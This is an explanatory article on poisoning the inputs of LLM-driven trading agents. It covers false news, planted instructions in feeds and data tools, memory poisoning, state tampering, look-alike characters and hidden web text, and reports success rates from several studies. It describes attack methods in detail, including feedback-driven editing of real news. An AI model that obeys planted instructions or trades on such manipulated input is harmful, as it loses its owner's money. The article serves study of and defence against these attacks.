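# Prompt poisoning of AI trading bots: how false signals, planted instructions and false memories cause harmful trades

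## How an AI trading agent decides, and which of its inputs an attacker can reach

An AI trading agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, reads market data and text and decides on orders, which the program then places automatically. Older trading bots follow fixed rules in code, such as buying when a price rises above its average. People use a language model because it can also read a news story, a post on X or a page of instructions from the agent's owner. An attacker who corrupts that text can make the agent buy or sell to its owner's harm, even while the code, the keys and the connection to the exchange all work as designed.

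Prompt poisoning is an umbrella term for corrupting any text a trading agent reads so that it makes harmful trades. That text can be news, the output of a data tool, the agent's stored records or its written strategy. The term is not settled, and researchers use several overlapping names for the attacks it covers.

### From prices and text to an order

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes an agent small enough to show the steps clearly. It is 130 lines of Python built around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024. For each trading day, the program collects one stock's prices, trading volume, and indicators computed from past prices, such as moving averages. It adds text from news and social media, then sends everything to the model with the strategy prompt, which is the standing instructions on how to trade and what limits to respect. In this agent,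 the prompt describes a trend follower. The model should lean towards buying when the price is above its 20-day and 50-day averages, lean towards selling when it is below them, and hold only one position at a time. A further line sets the mode, from aggressive to conservative. The model replies in a fixed format with about a sentence of reasoning, and the program turns the reply into an order.

Wang and Saxena write the whole decision as a mapping:

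$$\pi(m_d, x_d) = (\alpha_d, q_d, tp_d, sl_d)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $d$ is the trading day. The agent takes the market snapshot $m_d$ and the text $x_d$ as inputs. It outputs an action $\alpha_d$ (BUY, SELL or HOLD), a whole number of shares $q_d$, and two exit prices. It closes the position at the take-profit price $tp_d$ to take a gain, or sells at the stop-loss price $sl_d$ to limit a loss. Because the model chooses both exit prices, corrupted text can in principle shift the stop-loss along with the trade whose losses it is meant to limit.

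An attacker can also target two inputs that the notation does not show. One is the strategy prompt, which is part of $\pi$. The other is the record of current holdings and cash balance that the program gives the model.

In their simulations, Wang and Saxena gave the agent $10,000 of equity (the owner's own money) and $10,000 of margin (money borrowed from the broker), for a total of $20,000 in buying power. Suppose this agent holds nothing and is looking at a stock priced at $100. The price is between its two averages, the news is dull, and the agent is about to answer HOLD with a quantity of zero. That answer is its benign baseline, the decision it makes on the same data without an attack. If a false report turns the HOLD into a BUY with all the buying power, the account ends up with 200 shares, and a 5% fall in the price would then cost $1,000, a tenth of the owner's money. HOLD was the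 benign decision for ten of the fifteen US stocks in Wang and Saxena's main test.

### Three designs

Real agents usually involve more than one model call. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a framework for stress-testing trading agents, distinguishes two common designs. In an adaptive agent, such as the open project AI-Trader, the model chooses which tools to call and in what order. It might look up a price, search for news about the company, check its holdings and then place an order. What it reads early on affects what it looks up next, so a false item can distort the research as well as the final decision. A procedural agent, such as NoFX or ValueCell, runs analysis, decision and execution stages in a fixed order, and the model fills in each stage. Wang and Saxena's agent is a procedural agent with a single stage.

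The third design is a team of model-driven agents with different roles, which pass reports to one another before one of them trades. Wang and Saxena built teams with three topologies, or patterns of who reports to whom. In the linear version, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to the trader. In the star version, three analysts (one for company fundamentals, one for price patterns, one for sentiment) each report to an aggregator, which briefs the trader. In the debate version, three analysts form separate views and debate them for two rounds, and then the trader acts on the full record. The trader in a team may never see the original headline, only another agent's interpretation of it.

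Wang and Saxena argue that their single-call agent is the realistic one for ordinary customers. Teams of agents and long chains of calls take minutes per decision, they say, and by then a piece of news has lost its trading value. They add that a customer who runs an agent across many stocks every day will want a cheap model. The argument about speed is persuasive for someone who trades on headlines, but less so for an investor whose agent rebalances a portfolio at regular intervals and can take ten minutes per decision.

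### What is in use

On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began a beta that lets customers connect AI agents of their choice to its trading platform. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for using tools and data sources that others publish. Each agent trades from a separate account and can reach only the money its owner deposits there. At launch, agents could trade only equities. In its disclosures, Robinhood (2026) warned that an agent may place orders without the customer's input on each one, and said that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents.

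Four months later the company announced Robinhood Agents, a version for people with no technical background that is built into its app. The customer names an agent, picks a model and describes a strategy in plain English. By default the customer must approve each trade, but they can turn this off. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of the roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but Robinhood (2026), in its announcement of 29 September, said only that the product was "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers". The company also reported that more than 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts describes those uses as transactions, but looking up a price also counts as using a tool, so there were probably far fewer trades.

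Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed Robinhood's beta with similar moves, according to Wang and Saxena. In the title of its June 2026 announcement, Interactive Brokers describes its service as informed by agents and controlled by the client, which suggests it is closer to advice than to delegation. Roberts reports that Public, eToro and the crypto exchange Coinbase let customers connect their own agents over MCP.

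Coinbase has gone furthest in crypto. It opened its accounts to outside AI tools in June 2026, added US stocks and exchange-traded funds in September and extended the service to global derivatives in early November, according to BTC-ECHO's *Krypto handeln per Chat?*. Later in November it released a plugin for trading inside ChatGPT, which requires the customer to approve every order on a confirmation card. The Paypers' *Coinbase launches trading plugin for ChatGPT* notes that customers can also cap the size of each trade and the volume over 24 hours, and stop an agent after a set loss, with Coinbase's servers enforcing the limits. But Coinbase's separate connection for automated trading does not require approval for each order, according to iProUP's *ChatGPT permite comprar Bitcoin y operar con criptomonedas*. Coinbase advises customers to give an agent a separate portfolio with limited funds,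 but iProUP reports that these portfolios hold only spot crypto (coins bought outright) and that US futures trade only from the main portfolio, so customers can't isolate an agent that trades US futures in this way.

Some crypto agents use a wallet instead of a broker or exchange account. The agent's software can then use the cryptographic key that signs transfers, so it can send coins to any address, and a completed transfer generally can't be reversed. Attackers have already stolen from such agents.

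The models in these products are newer than most of the ones researchers have attacked. In the demonstration that Roberts watched, a Robinhood customer could choose between GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Wang and Saxena tested mostly on GPT-4o-mini, with smaller checks on other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Robinhood is offering the lower-end Luna free until the end of the year, which fits what Wang and Saxena expect, that retail customers will run cheap models, though today's cheap models are not those of 2024. The experiments are better evidence of how these attacks work than of how often they would succeed against an agent set up this month.

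### Instructions and evidence in one stream of text

A conventional trading bot keeps its rules in code and receives prices as numeric data, so a false price cannot rewrite the rules. A language model receives its instructions and data as one sequence of text and computes its answer from all of it. In Wang and Saxena's agent, that sequence contains the trader's role, the mode, the news, the trend rule, the current position, the prices and the cash available. Developers can mark which parts come from the operator and which from outside, and AI companies train their models to give the operator's part priority. This training makes a model less likely to obey outside text but does not rule it out.

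In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, so that it obeys the attacker instead of its operator. The attack works when the model treats data as a command. Information injection plants false evidence, such as an invented report that a chief executive has been arrested. A model that acts on this report is still following its operator's instructions, because its strategy prompt tells it to take account of news. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would be exposed, because the false report appears where a true one would.

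Wang and Saxena describe planted instructions as an attack on the control plane and false news as an attack on the data plane. False news worked far better on their agent. The two can overlap. One of their five techniques for false news gives the agent a few selected facts and asks it to consider only those. They count this as evidence, though it is also partly an order.

The terminology is even less consistent. Yan and colleagues use "prompt injection" for editing the agent's own decision prompt so that its directional signals point the wrong way, which requires access to the operator's system. They call planting false news "data fabrication". Two papers on prompt injection may therefore cover attackers with very different capabilities, so it is safer to compare attacks by where the text enters and what the attacker needs to put it there.

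| Entry point | What the agent takes from it | Access the attacker needs | Instructions or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | News, rumours, market mood | An account on a platform that the agent's news feed collects from | Mostly evidence |
| Data tools | Prices, headlines and social data returned on request | Control of the tool's server or of its replies; for tools that relay public text, the ability to post | Either |
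| Strategy prompt | Goals, trading rules, limits | Write access to the operator's settings or to the prompt on its way to the model | Instructions |
| Memory | Past trades and notes kept between sessions | Write access to the stored records, or a message that the agent will save by itself | Either |
| Account records | Positions, completed orders (fills), cash | The ability to alter account files or the replies that follow each order | Evidence |
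| Messages between agents | Analysts' reports and recommendations | A public post that one agent repeats to the next, or control of one agent or channel | Either |

The rows differ widely in what an attacker needs. Wang and Saxena assume the weakest attacker they can define, one who can only post. This attacker does not know the model or the prompt, cannot touch the code, and has neither capital nor a brokerage account. Yan and colleagues mostly assume access to the agent's system. They put a compromised MCP server between the agent and its tools for prices, X and Reddit, rewrote decision prompts, and added fabricated trades to the files in which the agent keeps its positions. They also designed a fourth attack that falsifies the feedback the agent receives after each action. They call the third attack memory poisoning and the fourth state tampering. Both give the agent false information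 about its own account, but memory poisoning corrupts stored records that the agent later relies on, while state tampering corrupts feedback as it arrives.

An intruder who can edit the strategy file on someone's computer can often take the keys as well, and then has no need to fool the model. This is less of a concern where outsiders run the components. A customer who connects a third-party agent to Robinhood shares account data with an AI provider, and Robinhood discloses that the data then leave its security environment. A data tool may belong to yet another company. The first two rows of the table can also overlap. One paid add-on for Robinhood Agents tracks emerging stories in social chatter about thousands of US stocks. If such a service fails to filter out coordinated false posts, they reach the agent through a data product that the agent's owner pays for.

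### Two ways of counting a success

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked decisions that count as successes, but they do not all define success the same way. Suppose an attacker wants the agent that was about to HOLD to buy instead, and shows it the same false good news in ten separate runs. The agent answers BUY five times, SELL twice and HOLD three times. The ASR is 70% if any change from the benign baseline counts as a success, but 50% if only BUY counts.

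Wang and Saxena use the first definition and count a change in either the action or the quantity, because any predictable change may be worth money to somebody. In one set of 990 runs, built from 22 kinds of invented event, 543 decisions changed, an ASR of 55%. In 474 of them the agent took the exact action the false event was meant to produce, which gives 48% on the stricter definition. That figure slightly understates the attack's effect. In 60 of the other 69 changed decisions, false bad news meant to cause a sale instead made the agent do nothing when it would otherwise have bought, which is still a move in the intended direction.

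Some of the changes could have been due to chance, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time. To test for this, Wang and Saxena reran the unattacked inputs ten times for each of fifteen stocks, and none of the 150 decisions changed. They acknowledge that this test doesn't show whether adding a harmless block of text would also have changed some decisions.

Both definitions also miss attacks that reinforce what the agent was already going to do. If an agent is about to buy, false good news that leaves the number of shares unchanged scores zero, even if it would have kept the agent buying after the real signals turned negative. An ASR also counts decisions and doesn't measure money. Yan and colleagues measure financial results with a backtest, a replay of a trading strategy on historical prices, in which each agent starts with $5,000 and trades through one October.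 The researchers compare the attacked and unattacked accounts on measures such as total return and drawdown, the fall in an account's value from its peak to a later low. An attack that changes a single decision can have a low ASR but cause a large loss if that decision commits the whole account.

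## False news that the agent accepts as evidence

False news can reach a trading agent through any public channel its feed collects from, such as X, Reddit or an investor forum. If the agent reads about a made-up investigation and sells, it breaks no rule, because its task is to act on news.

Safety training offers little protection against false news because a false claim about a company contains no instruction for the model to refuse. The model also has little to check the claim against, since the supposed event is dated after its training data ends and the agent in Wang and Saxena's tests has no tools for finding a second report.

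Human traders have fallen for false news too. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House, and US shares lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. That attack depended on one highly trusted account, whereas the attacker in Wang and Saxena's study can use any account whose posts reach the feed.

### Fifteen stocks and five ways of falsifying

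Wang and Saxena wrote 25 false news items, with five wordings for each of five techniques. They added each item to the news that their GPT-4o-mini agent read about 15 US companies, including Apple and the oil producer Devon Energy. They ran every combination of item and company ten times in a simulator with historical prices, which gave 3,750 decisions.

| Technique | What the false item contains | Mean ASR |
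|---|---|---|
| Single false fact | One concrete event, such as an executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| False indicator panel | Invented readings of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Staged agreement | The same conclusion from several supposed sources | 61.6% |
| Selected evidence | A few chosen facts, with a request to consider only those | 52.5% |
| Vague sentiment | A claim that the mood has turned, with no facts | 50.7% |

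The mean ASR was 61.7%, against 13.8% for planted instructions. Random variation can't explain this, since none of the 150 decisions changed in the test without an attack. Of all the successful attacks in the main test, including those with planted instructions, 95.1% changed the action and the rest changed only the number of shares.

Two of the false facts worked in all ten runs on each of the 15 stocks. One reported the chief executive's arrest, and the other said the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Ten runs on the same stock are nearly identical, so Wang and Saxena count the 15 stocks as the sample, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 100% for the success rate. The two items didn't originally name the company, but adding the name made no difference.

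Some of these successes might have cost the owner nothing. The agent held no shares at the start of each decision, so when bad news turned a HOLD into a SELL, it was trying to sell shares it didn't own. Wang and Saxena treat this as opening a short position, a bet that the price will fall. But their strategy prompt describes selling only as a way to close a position, and a broker that doesn't allow short sales would reject the order.

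### What decides whether a false story works

False items changed 68% of decisions on the ten stocks where the agent would otherwise have chosen HOLD, and 48% on the five where it would have chosen BUY. The gap was widest for the false indicator panel, which changed 91% of the HOLD decisions and 12% of the BUY decisions.

Wang and Saxena explain the gap by arguing that a false panel can give an agent a reason to trade when it had none, but can't overturn a purchase that the real indicators already support. Part of the gap probably has a simpler explanation. They describe the panel as bullish, meaning that it points to a rising price, and the example they print favours buying. If an agent that was about to buy sees such a panel and still buys, the attack is counted as a failure. The results for single false facts also fit this explanation. The two most effective false facts are bad news, and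 the technique scored 100% against agents about to buy but only 69% against agents about to hold. The 12% is therefore weak evidence that an agent would resist a false panel that contradicted its plan.

Results also varied widely between stocks, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, a bigger gap than between the best and worst techniques. These figures don't provide a sound ranking of companies because each stock had only one benign baseline on the test date. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the agent's leaning from the effects of the company's size, its sector and how much the model already knows about it. The agent's leaning also changes from day to day. Amazon was a HOLD in the main test and a BUY in a smaller test on another date.

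That smaller test varied the agent's trading mode on five stocks. The ASR was 70% in aggressive mode, 55% in medium and 28% in conservative. Conservative mode blocked every attack on Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which the agent was about to hold, but 70% of attacks still succeeded on Tesla and Amazon, which it was about to buy. A cautious prompt seems to stop the agent from opening a trade because of a rumour, but not to make it more sceptical of rumours that give it a reason not to trade.

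In another test the agent already owned the stock, and the attacks changed none of its decisions. This doesn't show that the agent resisted the attacks either, because it was about to sell even without them, and the false report favoured selling.

The attack's success also depended on the kind of event. In the 990 runs with invented events, the mean ASR was 67% for false regulatory and legal news, 64% for false news about executives, insiders and short sellers, and 26% for stories about market mood. Concrete events also gave the attacker more control over what the agent did. When false news about executives and insiders changed a decision, the agent took the intended action 97% of the time, compared with 52% for stories about mood.

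These categories are only a rough guide, though. Among regulatory events, a rumour of export controls changed 87% of decisions, while a false report of an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission changed 29%. Good news also changed more decisions than bad news in every matched pair. For example, a false report of strong earnings changed 71% and one of weak earnings 22%. Wang and Saxena attribute this to the many agents that owned nothing and were about to hold, since good news gives such an agent a reason to buy while bad news often doesn't change its decision.

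The agent seems to barely check whether a story makes sense for the company. A rumour that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a company's drug changed 80% of decisions, although none of the 15 companies is a drug maker. The agent does check which company a story is about. When Wang and Saxena showed it a false report that named a different company, the mean ASR was only 7%, and in most of those cases a report about another technology company led it to trade Nvidia.

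#### Cues of credibility

Wang and Saxena claim that the wording of a story matters more than its content. A false report of a chief executive's arrest had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. When they removed either the mention of a source or the urgent wording, the ASR fell to 0%, although the alleged event was the same. Adding a warning that the reports were unconfirmed cut the ASR by 60% to 80%, while the length of the item made little difference.

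The evidence for this is limited. The fall from 100% to 0% comes from one claim about one stock, with five runs for each wording. The model ran with very little randomness, so the five runs are closer to one observation than to five. Other results from the study suggest that the effect varies. Friendly acquisition rumours changed 78% of decisions, even though the only acquisition rumour quoted in the paper is worded as unconfirmed. Wording clearly can matter, but the experiment doesn't show how often it decides the outcome.

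Wang and Saxena added between 12 and 240 other headlines to the false one for each of three stocks, and the attack still succeeded in all 60 runs. However, they drew these headlines from a pool of twelve general items about the economy. They haven't tested what happens when the agent also reads genuine reports that contradict the false one. Such reports would probably appear within minutes if someone invented the arrest of a famous chief executive.

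### Larger models and labelled attacks

Wang and Saxena also tested five of their strongest items on GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family as GPT-4o-mini, with five stocks and three runs each. The mean ASR was 44%, down from 65% on GPT-4o-mini. The false indicator panel and the staged agreement changed none of GPT-4o's decisions, but the two false facts still changed 93%. Wang and Saxena conclude that a larger model detects when a false item contradicts the real indicators in its input, but that nothing in the input contradicts an invented arrest.

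GPT-5, a newer model that reasons at length before it answers, had a mean ASR of 45%, about the same as GPT-4o's. The false panel changed 60% of its decisions, and false facts changed fewer, 43%. GPT-5 held no Apple or Microsoft shares, and the report of an arrest never changed its decisions on those stocks. Wang and Saxena treat this as a narrow kind of robustness, but an agent that believed the report could also have answered HOLD because it had no shares to sell.

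In all of these tests, Wang and Saxena placed the false item after the real news, under a label that marked it as adversarial, which a real attacker wouldn't do. They therefore compared this setup with one where the same item appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed. They used the twelve invented events that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini and ran each one three times on each of three stocks, for 108 runs per model in each condition.

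| Model | ASR when labelled | ASR when blended into the feed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune only when the false news item was labelled. The item's position also differed between the two conditions, so the label may not explain the whole change, but the result is a good reason to distrust any test that labels its attacks. GPT-5's 45% could also be too low, since Wang and Saxena tested it only with the label.

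None of these models is among the strongest available now. The newest models tested against this kind of attack were used for forecasting. A forecasting system searches a news archive and gives the articles it finds to a language model, which makes a prediction. The system doesn't place orders, but a trading agent that looks up its own news goes through much the same steps before it trades.

### Planted articles in forecasting systems

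In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) attacked forecasters built on small open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They collected 500 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, mostly from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. For each question, they used a language model to write false news articles supporting one answer, then added these to an archive of 17.4 million real articles. The forecaster searched the archive, rated the relevance of each article it found, summarised the most relevant ones and took the median of five predictions.

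In the main series of tests, the false articles supported a "yes" answer. A single article raised 56% of the forecasts that had been below 50% to above 50%. Five articles did this to 74% of them, and ten articles to 89%. In one example, the estimated chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025, which did not happen, rose from 15% to 95% after the forecaster read five false articles.

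Part of the effect came from adding more text. When Lu and Zhang instead added five balanced articles on the same topic, 30% of the low forecasts still crossed the threshold, and 12% crossed it when they merely ran the forecaster a second time. The false content of the five articles therefore accounts for about 44 percentage points. Even without an attack, all the forecasters scored worse than a rule that gives every question a 15% chance of "yes", which was the share of questions where "yes" was correct. Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger models may be less likely to accept false news.

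Selecting articles more carefully didn't protect against false news. Lu and Zhang told one forecaster to be wary of reports with a single source and to keep only the most relevant articles. It made better forecasts when there was no attack, but five false articles still moved 77% of its low forecasts. The false articles were about the exact question being forecast, so their relevance scores averaged 5.8 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for real articles. As a result, stricter selection removed mostly real news. On average, 3.7 of the 5 articles that the strict forecaster kept were false, compared with 4.1 of the 10 that the ordinary one kept.

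The publisher's name made almost no difference. The average forecast moved by 0.215 when the false articles carried the names of major news agencies and by 0.212 when they carried the names of obscure websites. This seems to conflict with Wang and Saxena's result, and they suggest that a trading agent gives weight to sources that a forecaster ignores. But both results could easily be true, because the two experiments changed different things. Lu and Zhang changed only the publisher's name and kept any quotes from officials and analysts in the article, while Wang and Saxena removed words from the claim itself. Lu and Zhang's forecasters also worked from bullet-point summaries, which may have left out the publisher.

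### The same attack on newer models

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash and Grok 4.20. Their attacker knows the forecasting question and can publish an article, but can't see the model or its searches. The study used 183 questions about stocks, such as the return over the next five days, and archives of real market news from four periods in 2026. For these questions, each false article reported an invented event without giving a price or a forecast, so the model had to work out which way the stock would move.

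Newer models are still vulnerable to false news. The researchers first placed a false article at the top of five passages that the model would read. Across three of the models combined, 82% of the stock forecasts that had contradicted the article reversed to agree with it. Claude Sonnet 5 was the least affected, at 75%, and Grok 4.20 the most, at 97%. On 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and the economy, the reversal rate was 74%.

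Zhang and Stadie also ran a control that Wang and Saxena lacked. They replaced the false article with a genuine one that the system hadn't already found. The genuine article changed 22% of decisions on stocks, compared with 64% for the false one, which suggests that some of the effect came from adding new information but most came from the invented claim.

The models could not reliably tell which articles were false. When Zhang and Stadie asked four of them about each passage separately, the models flagged 98% of the false articles but also 46% of the genuine ones. In the forecasting task, a simple system that had read the false article gave the invented event as the reason for its forecast 95% of the time and expressed doubt about the event 6% of the time.

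False news can also sway forecasts when the articles contradict each other. When Zhang and Stadie gave a simple system two false articles that argued for opposite directions, its forecasts usually followed one article or the other. The share of forecasts too small to act on fell to 31%, from 68% without an attack. A trading agent using these forecasts would take a real position based on whichever false article had more influence.

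These results assume that the model reads the false article. Zhang and Stadie then added it to the archive and let each system search as usual. Four simple systems that each made one forecast found it in 2% to 4% of runs, and a fifth, which combined keyword matching with a search by meaning, found it in 15%. They also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions. These systems use many agents or repeated runs, each with its own searches, and found the false article in about 90% of runs. The thorough research that makes such systems good forecasters also makes them much more likely to find a planted story.

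The two systems didn't always change their final forecast after finding the article. When they did their own searches, one reversed 33% of the stock forecasts that had opposed the article, and the other reversed 41%. Each of their agents or runs read many other passages, and the systems then combined several forecasts, so one false article had less weight. False articles also had less effect on longer-term forecasts. In a separate set of stock questions, a simple system given a false article directly reversed 72% of its seven-day forecasts but 54% of its thirty-day forecasts. An agent that trades on short-term news is probably more at risk than one that invests for months.

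An owner who checked only the systems' overall accuracy would have no reason to suspect that someone else was influencing the forecasts. A simple system got the direction right 52% of the time with the false article and 48% without it. But when the article pointed the right way, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%, and when it pointed the wrong way, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%. The attacker was guessing the direction, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

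### Small edits to real news

Attackers can alter genuine news instead of inventing whole events. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a system that makes small changes to financial news, such as altering a figure, replacing the cause of a price move, or attributing one company's results to a competitor. A filter keeps only edits that stay close to the original and that a detector is unlikely to flag. If the detector flags an item, the system rewrites it in a different style.

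The system also learns from its victim. After each round it records which types of edit changed the agent's decision, and it uses those types more often in the next round. The probability of choosing edit type $s$ is

$$P(s) = \frac{1 + \alpha h_s}{\sum_{s'} (1 + \alpha h_{s'})}$$

where $h_s$ is the number of times that type has changed a decision so far and $\alpha$ sets how strongly past success counts. Suppose there are three types, with four, one and zero successes, and $\alpha$ is 1. Their weights are then 5, 2 and 1, so the system picks the most successful type 62.5% of the time but still tries the others.

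This attacker needs much more than a public account. They must see the agent's decisions and returns, which most outsiders can't. They also need access to the operator's settings, because they add text to the agent's system prompt to induce a bias such as overconfidence or fear of losses. The attack therefore combines information injection with a change to the agent's instructions.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on an agent that traded Bitcoin over 60 days in March and April 2023. The agent kept a memory of past news and decisions, and the attacker added altered news every day. Altered items made up 69% of the news that the agent retrieved, but the attack success rate (ASR) was only 26.67%, or 16 of the 60 daily decisions. The ASR was 21.67% without feedback from the victim and 23.33% without the change to the system prompt. Giving the agent a summary of recent and similar past price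 movements reduced the ASR of the full attack to 18.33%.

These differences are small in absolute terms. The feedback accounts for three extra days out of 60, and the change to the system prompt for two. Liu and colleagues don't report a second run without an attack, so it isn't clear how many decisions would have changed by chance. Their results do show that the agent can read false news without changing its decisions. Items from a general-purpose method for generating fake news made up 73% of what the agent retrieved but changed only 15% of its decisions.

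The changed decisions didn't reliably reduce the agent's return. It gained 23.50% without an attack and 22.27% with the full attack. Under three competing attacks, which changed fewer decisions, it gained between 40% and 53%. Bitcoin was volatile over those two months, and a few altered trades could easily have raised or lowered the return.

### Why the success rates differ

The main figures from these four studies range from about 27% to 82%, but they are percentages of different things.

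| Study | How the false item reaches the model | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | The researchers put one item straight into the feed | Any change of action or quantity | 61.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | The agent retrieves altered news from a pool, and its system prompt changes too | Any change in the daily decision | 26.67% |
| Lu and Zhang | The forecaster searches an archive that contains one false article | A forecast below 50% rises above it | 56% |
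| Zhang and Stadie | The researchers put one article first among five passages | A stock forecast that opposed the article reverses | 82% |

Delivery explains much of the variation. If a false article reaches the model in a share $e$ of cases, the overall share of opposing forecasts that reverse is roughly

$$r = e \, r_1 + (1 - e) \, r_0$$

where $r_1$ is the share that reverse when the model reads the article and $r_0$ is the share that reverse anyway. For the best of Zhang and Stadie's simple systems, $e$ was 15%, $r_1$ was 76% and $r_0$ was 20%, which gives about 28%. Only about 8 points of that are due to the article. Wang and Saxena set $e$ to 100% by placing the item in the feed themselves, so their 61.7% describes an agent that has already read the false post. They did not measure how often a post on X would get that far.

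The percentages also depend on which cases are counted. Zhang and Stadie's 82% and Lu and Zhang's 56% exclude forecasts that already agreed with the attacker, while Wang and Saxena include every decision. When Zhang and Stadie counted any change between up, down and no clear call, the false article changed 64% of stock decisions, very close to Wang and Saxena's result. The systems are too different for one result to confirm the other, but the similarity suggests that the newer models aren't dramatically more resistant once they read a false story.

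Liu and colleagues' lower figure is harder to explain, because their agent read plenty of altered news. One likely reason is that their edits had to stay close to genuine articles, so they couldn't introduce anything as drastic as an arrest. Their agent also had a memory of earlier news to weigh against each new item. Wang and Saxena point out that two of their own items succeeded on all 15 stocks without feedback from the victim, but this compares their two best items with another study's average. Nobody has tried both methods on the same agent, so it is unclear how much an attacker gains from watching the victim's trades.

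## Tampered data: altered characters, hidden text and hijacked data tools

An owner who read the feed could have noticed the false stories that Wang and Saxena planted. An attacker can also tamper with data so that the agent receives something different from what a person sees on the page or what the real source sent. An owner who looks up the headline behind a bad trade may then find nothing wrong.

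### Look-alike characters and hidden text

Computers store each character as a number, under a standard called Unicode. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same have different numbers. If someone replaces a few letters in a company's name with lookalikes, the name looks normal to a reader, but a program searching for the exact name won't find it. Language models read text in tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. A lookalike letter can break a familiar name into rare pieces that the model no longer connects with the company.

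*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested character swaps on RoBERTa, an older language model set up to detect machine-written text. Swapping 5% of the characters let 13% of the samples escape detection, and swapping 20% let 41% escape. Newer chat models cope better. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular models read many look-alike characters as the originals but miss some, including one readable version of the digit 7.

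A web page's code can hide a phrase from readers by telling the browser not to display it or to display it at zero size. A program that collects the page's text may ignore these settings and pass the hidden phrase to the model along with the visible headline. The phrase can be an instruction or, as in the tests below, a few words of false bad news.

### One day of altered headlines

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, measured what both methods could cost a trading system. Their system traded ten large US companies, including Nvidia, Tesla and JPMorgan. A neural network forecast each stock's next price from the previous 50 days of trading. A language model matched each headline to a stock and scored its sentiment from −1 to 1. The system then combined the two signals:

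$$\Sigma = w_p \Delta + w_n \bar{s}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the predicted change in price, $\bar{s}$ is the average sentiment over seven days, and the weights $w_p$ and $w_n$ add up to 1. The system bet on a rise when $\Sigma$ was above a fixed threshold, bet on a fall when it was below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise held cash. The language model had less control over trades than in the agents described so far, because it supplied one number to a formula rather than choosing the trade.

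The researchers first used FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text. In a backtest from February 2024 to April 2025, the system started with $1 million and gained 19.22%, compared with 7.9% using the price forecast alone. They then altered every headline about one stock on one day, left everything else unchanged, and reran the full 14 months. They repeated this for each stock and each day with news, running about 8,000 tests.

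| | Look-alike letters | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on FinBERT | Failed to match 99.1% of headlines to the right stock | Reversed the sentiment of 65.6% of headlines |
| Average change in the 14-month return | −3.67 percentage points | −3.18 percentage points |
| Worst result | −17.7 percentage points | −17.7 percentage points |

On 1 August 2024, for example, the system matched eight of nine headlines to Nvidia before the researchers changed the letters and none afterwards. When they instead added a hidden negative phrase, seven of the nine scores went from positive to negative, and the two that were already negative fell further.

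Rizvani and colleagues describe the 17.7 points as a loss of annual return, but they measured it over the whole 14 months. It would have cut the gain from 19.22% to about 1.5%, and it is the worst result from thousands of tests. Both methods produced it with Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024, near the start of the backtest. A different trade that early changes how much money is available for later trades, so its effects can build up for more than a year. The effects can also help the owner, as when swapping letters in Nvidia's headlines one day later raised the return by 4.58 points. An attacker couldn't have known in advance how tampering on a given day would affect the return.

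The average loss is a better guide to the risk, but it is still surprisingly large. On average, altering one day's news about one stock cost the system almost a fifth of its profit. Swapping letters has much the same effect as deleting the headlines, so a brief fault in the news feed might have cost just as much. Rizvani and colleagues didn't test ordinary faults like this, so it's hard to tell whether trading systems in general are this fragile or theirs is unusually sensitive. They point out that the system usually stayed profitable after an attack, so its owner would have had little reason to investigate.

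#### Other models

The researchers also tried nine other models in place of FinBERT. The table shows six of them, with FinBERT for comparison.

| Model | Correct matches, original headlines | Correct matches, look-alike letters | Sentiment reversed by hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97% | 88% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 50% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 14% | 46% |
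| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91% | 12% | 86% |
| FinGPT | 93% | 13% | 84% |
| FinBERT | 90% | 1% | 66% |

OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, did best because it often recognised and corrected the Cyrillic letters. In the backtest, swapping letters changed its return by only 0.5 points on average, compared with 2.0 for GPT-5 and 3.5 for GPT-4o-mini. But reasoning isn't a reliable defence, because the related model o3 Pro matched only 46% of the altered headlines, and hidden text reversed 86% of its sentiment scores.

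Although the hidden phrase was negative, the average scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini barely moved, so increases in some scores must have cancelled out decreases in others. The phrase seems more likely to have confused the models than to have made the news seem bad to them.

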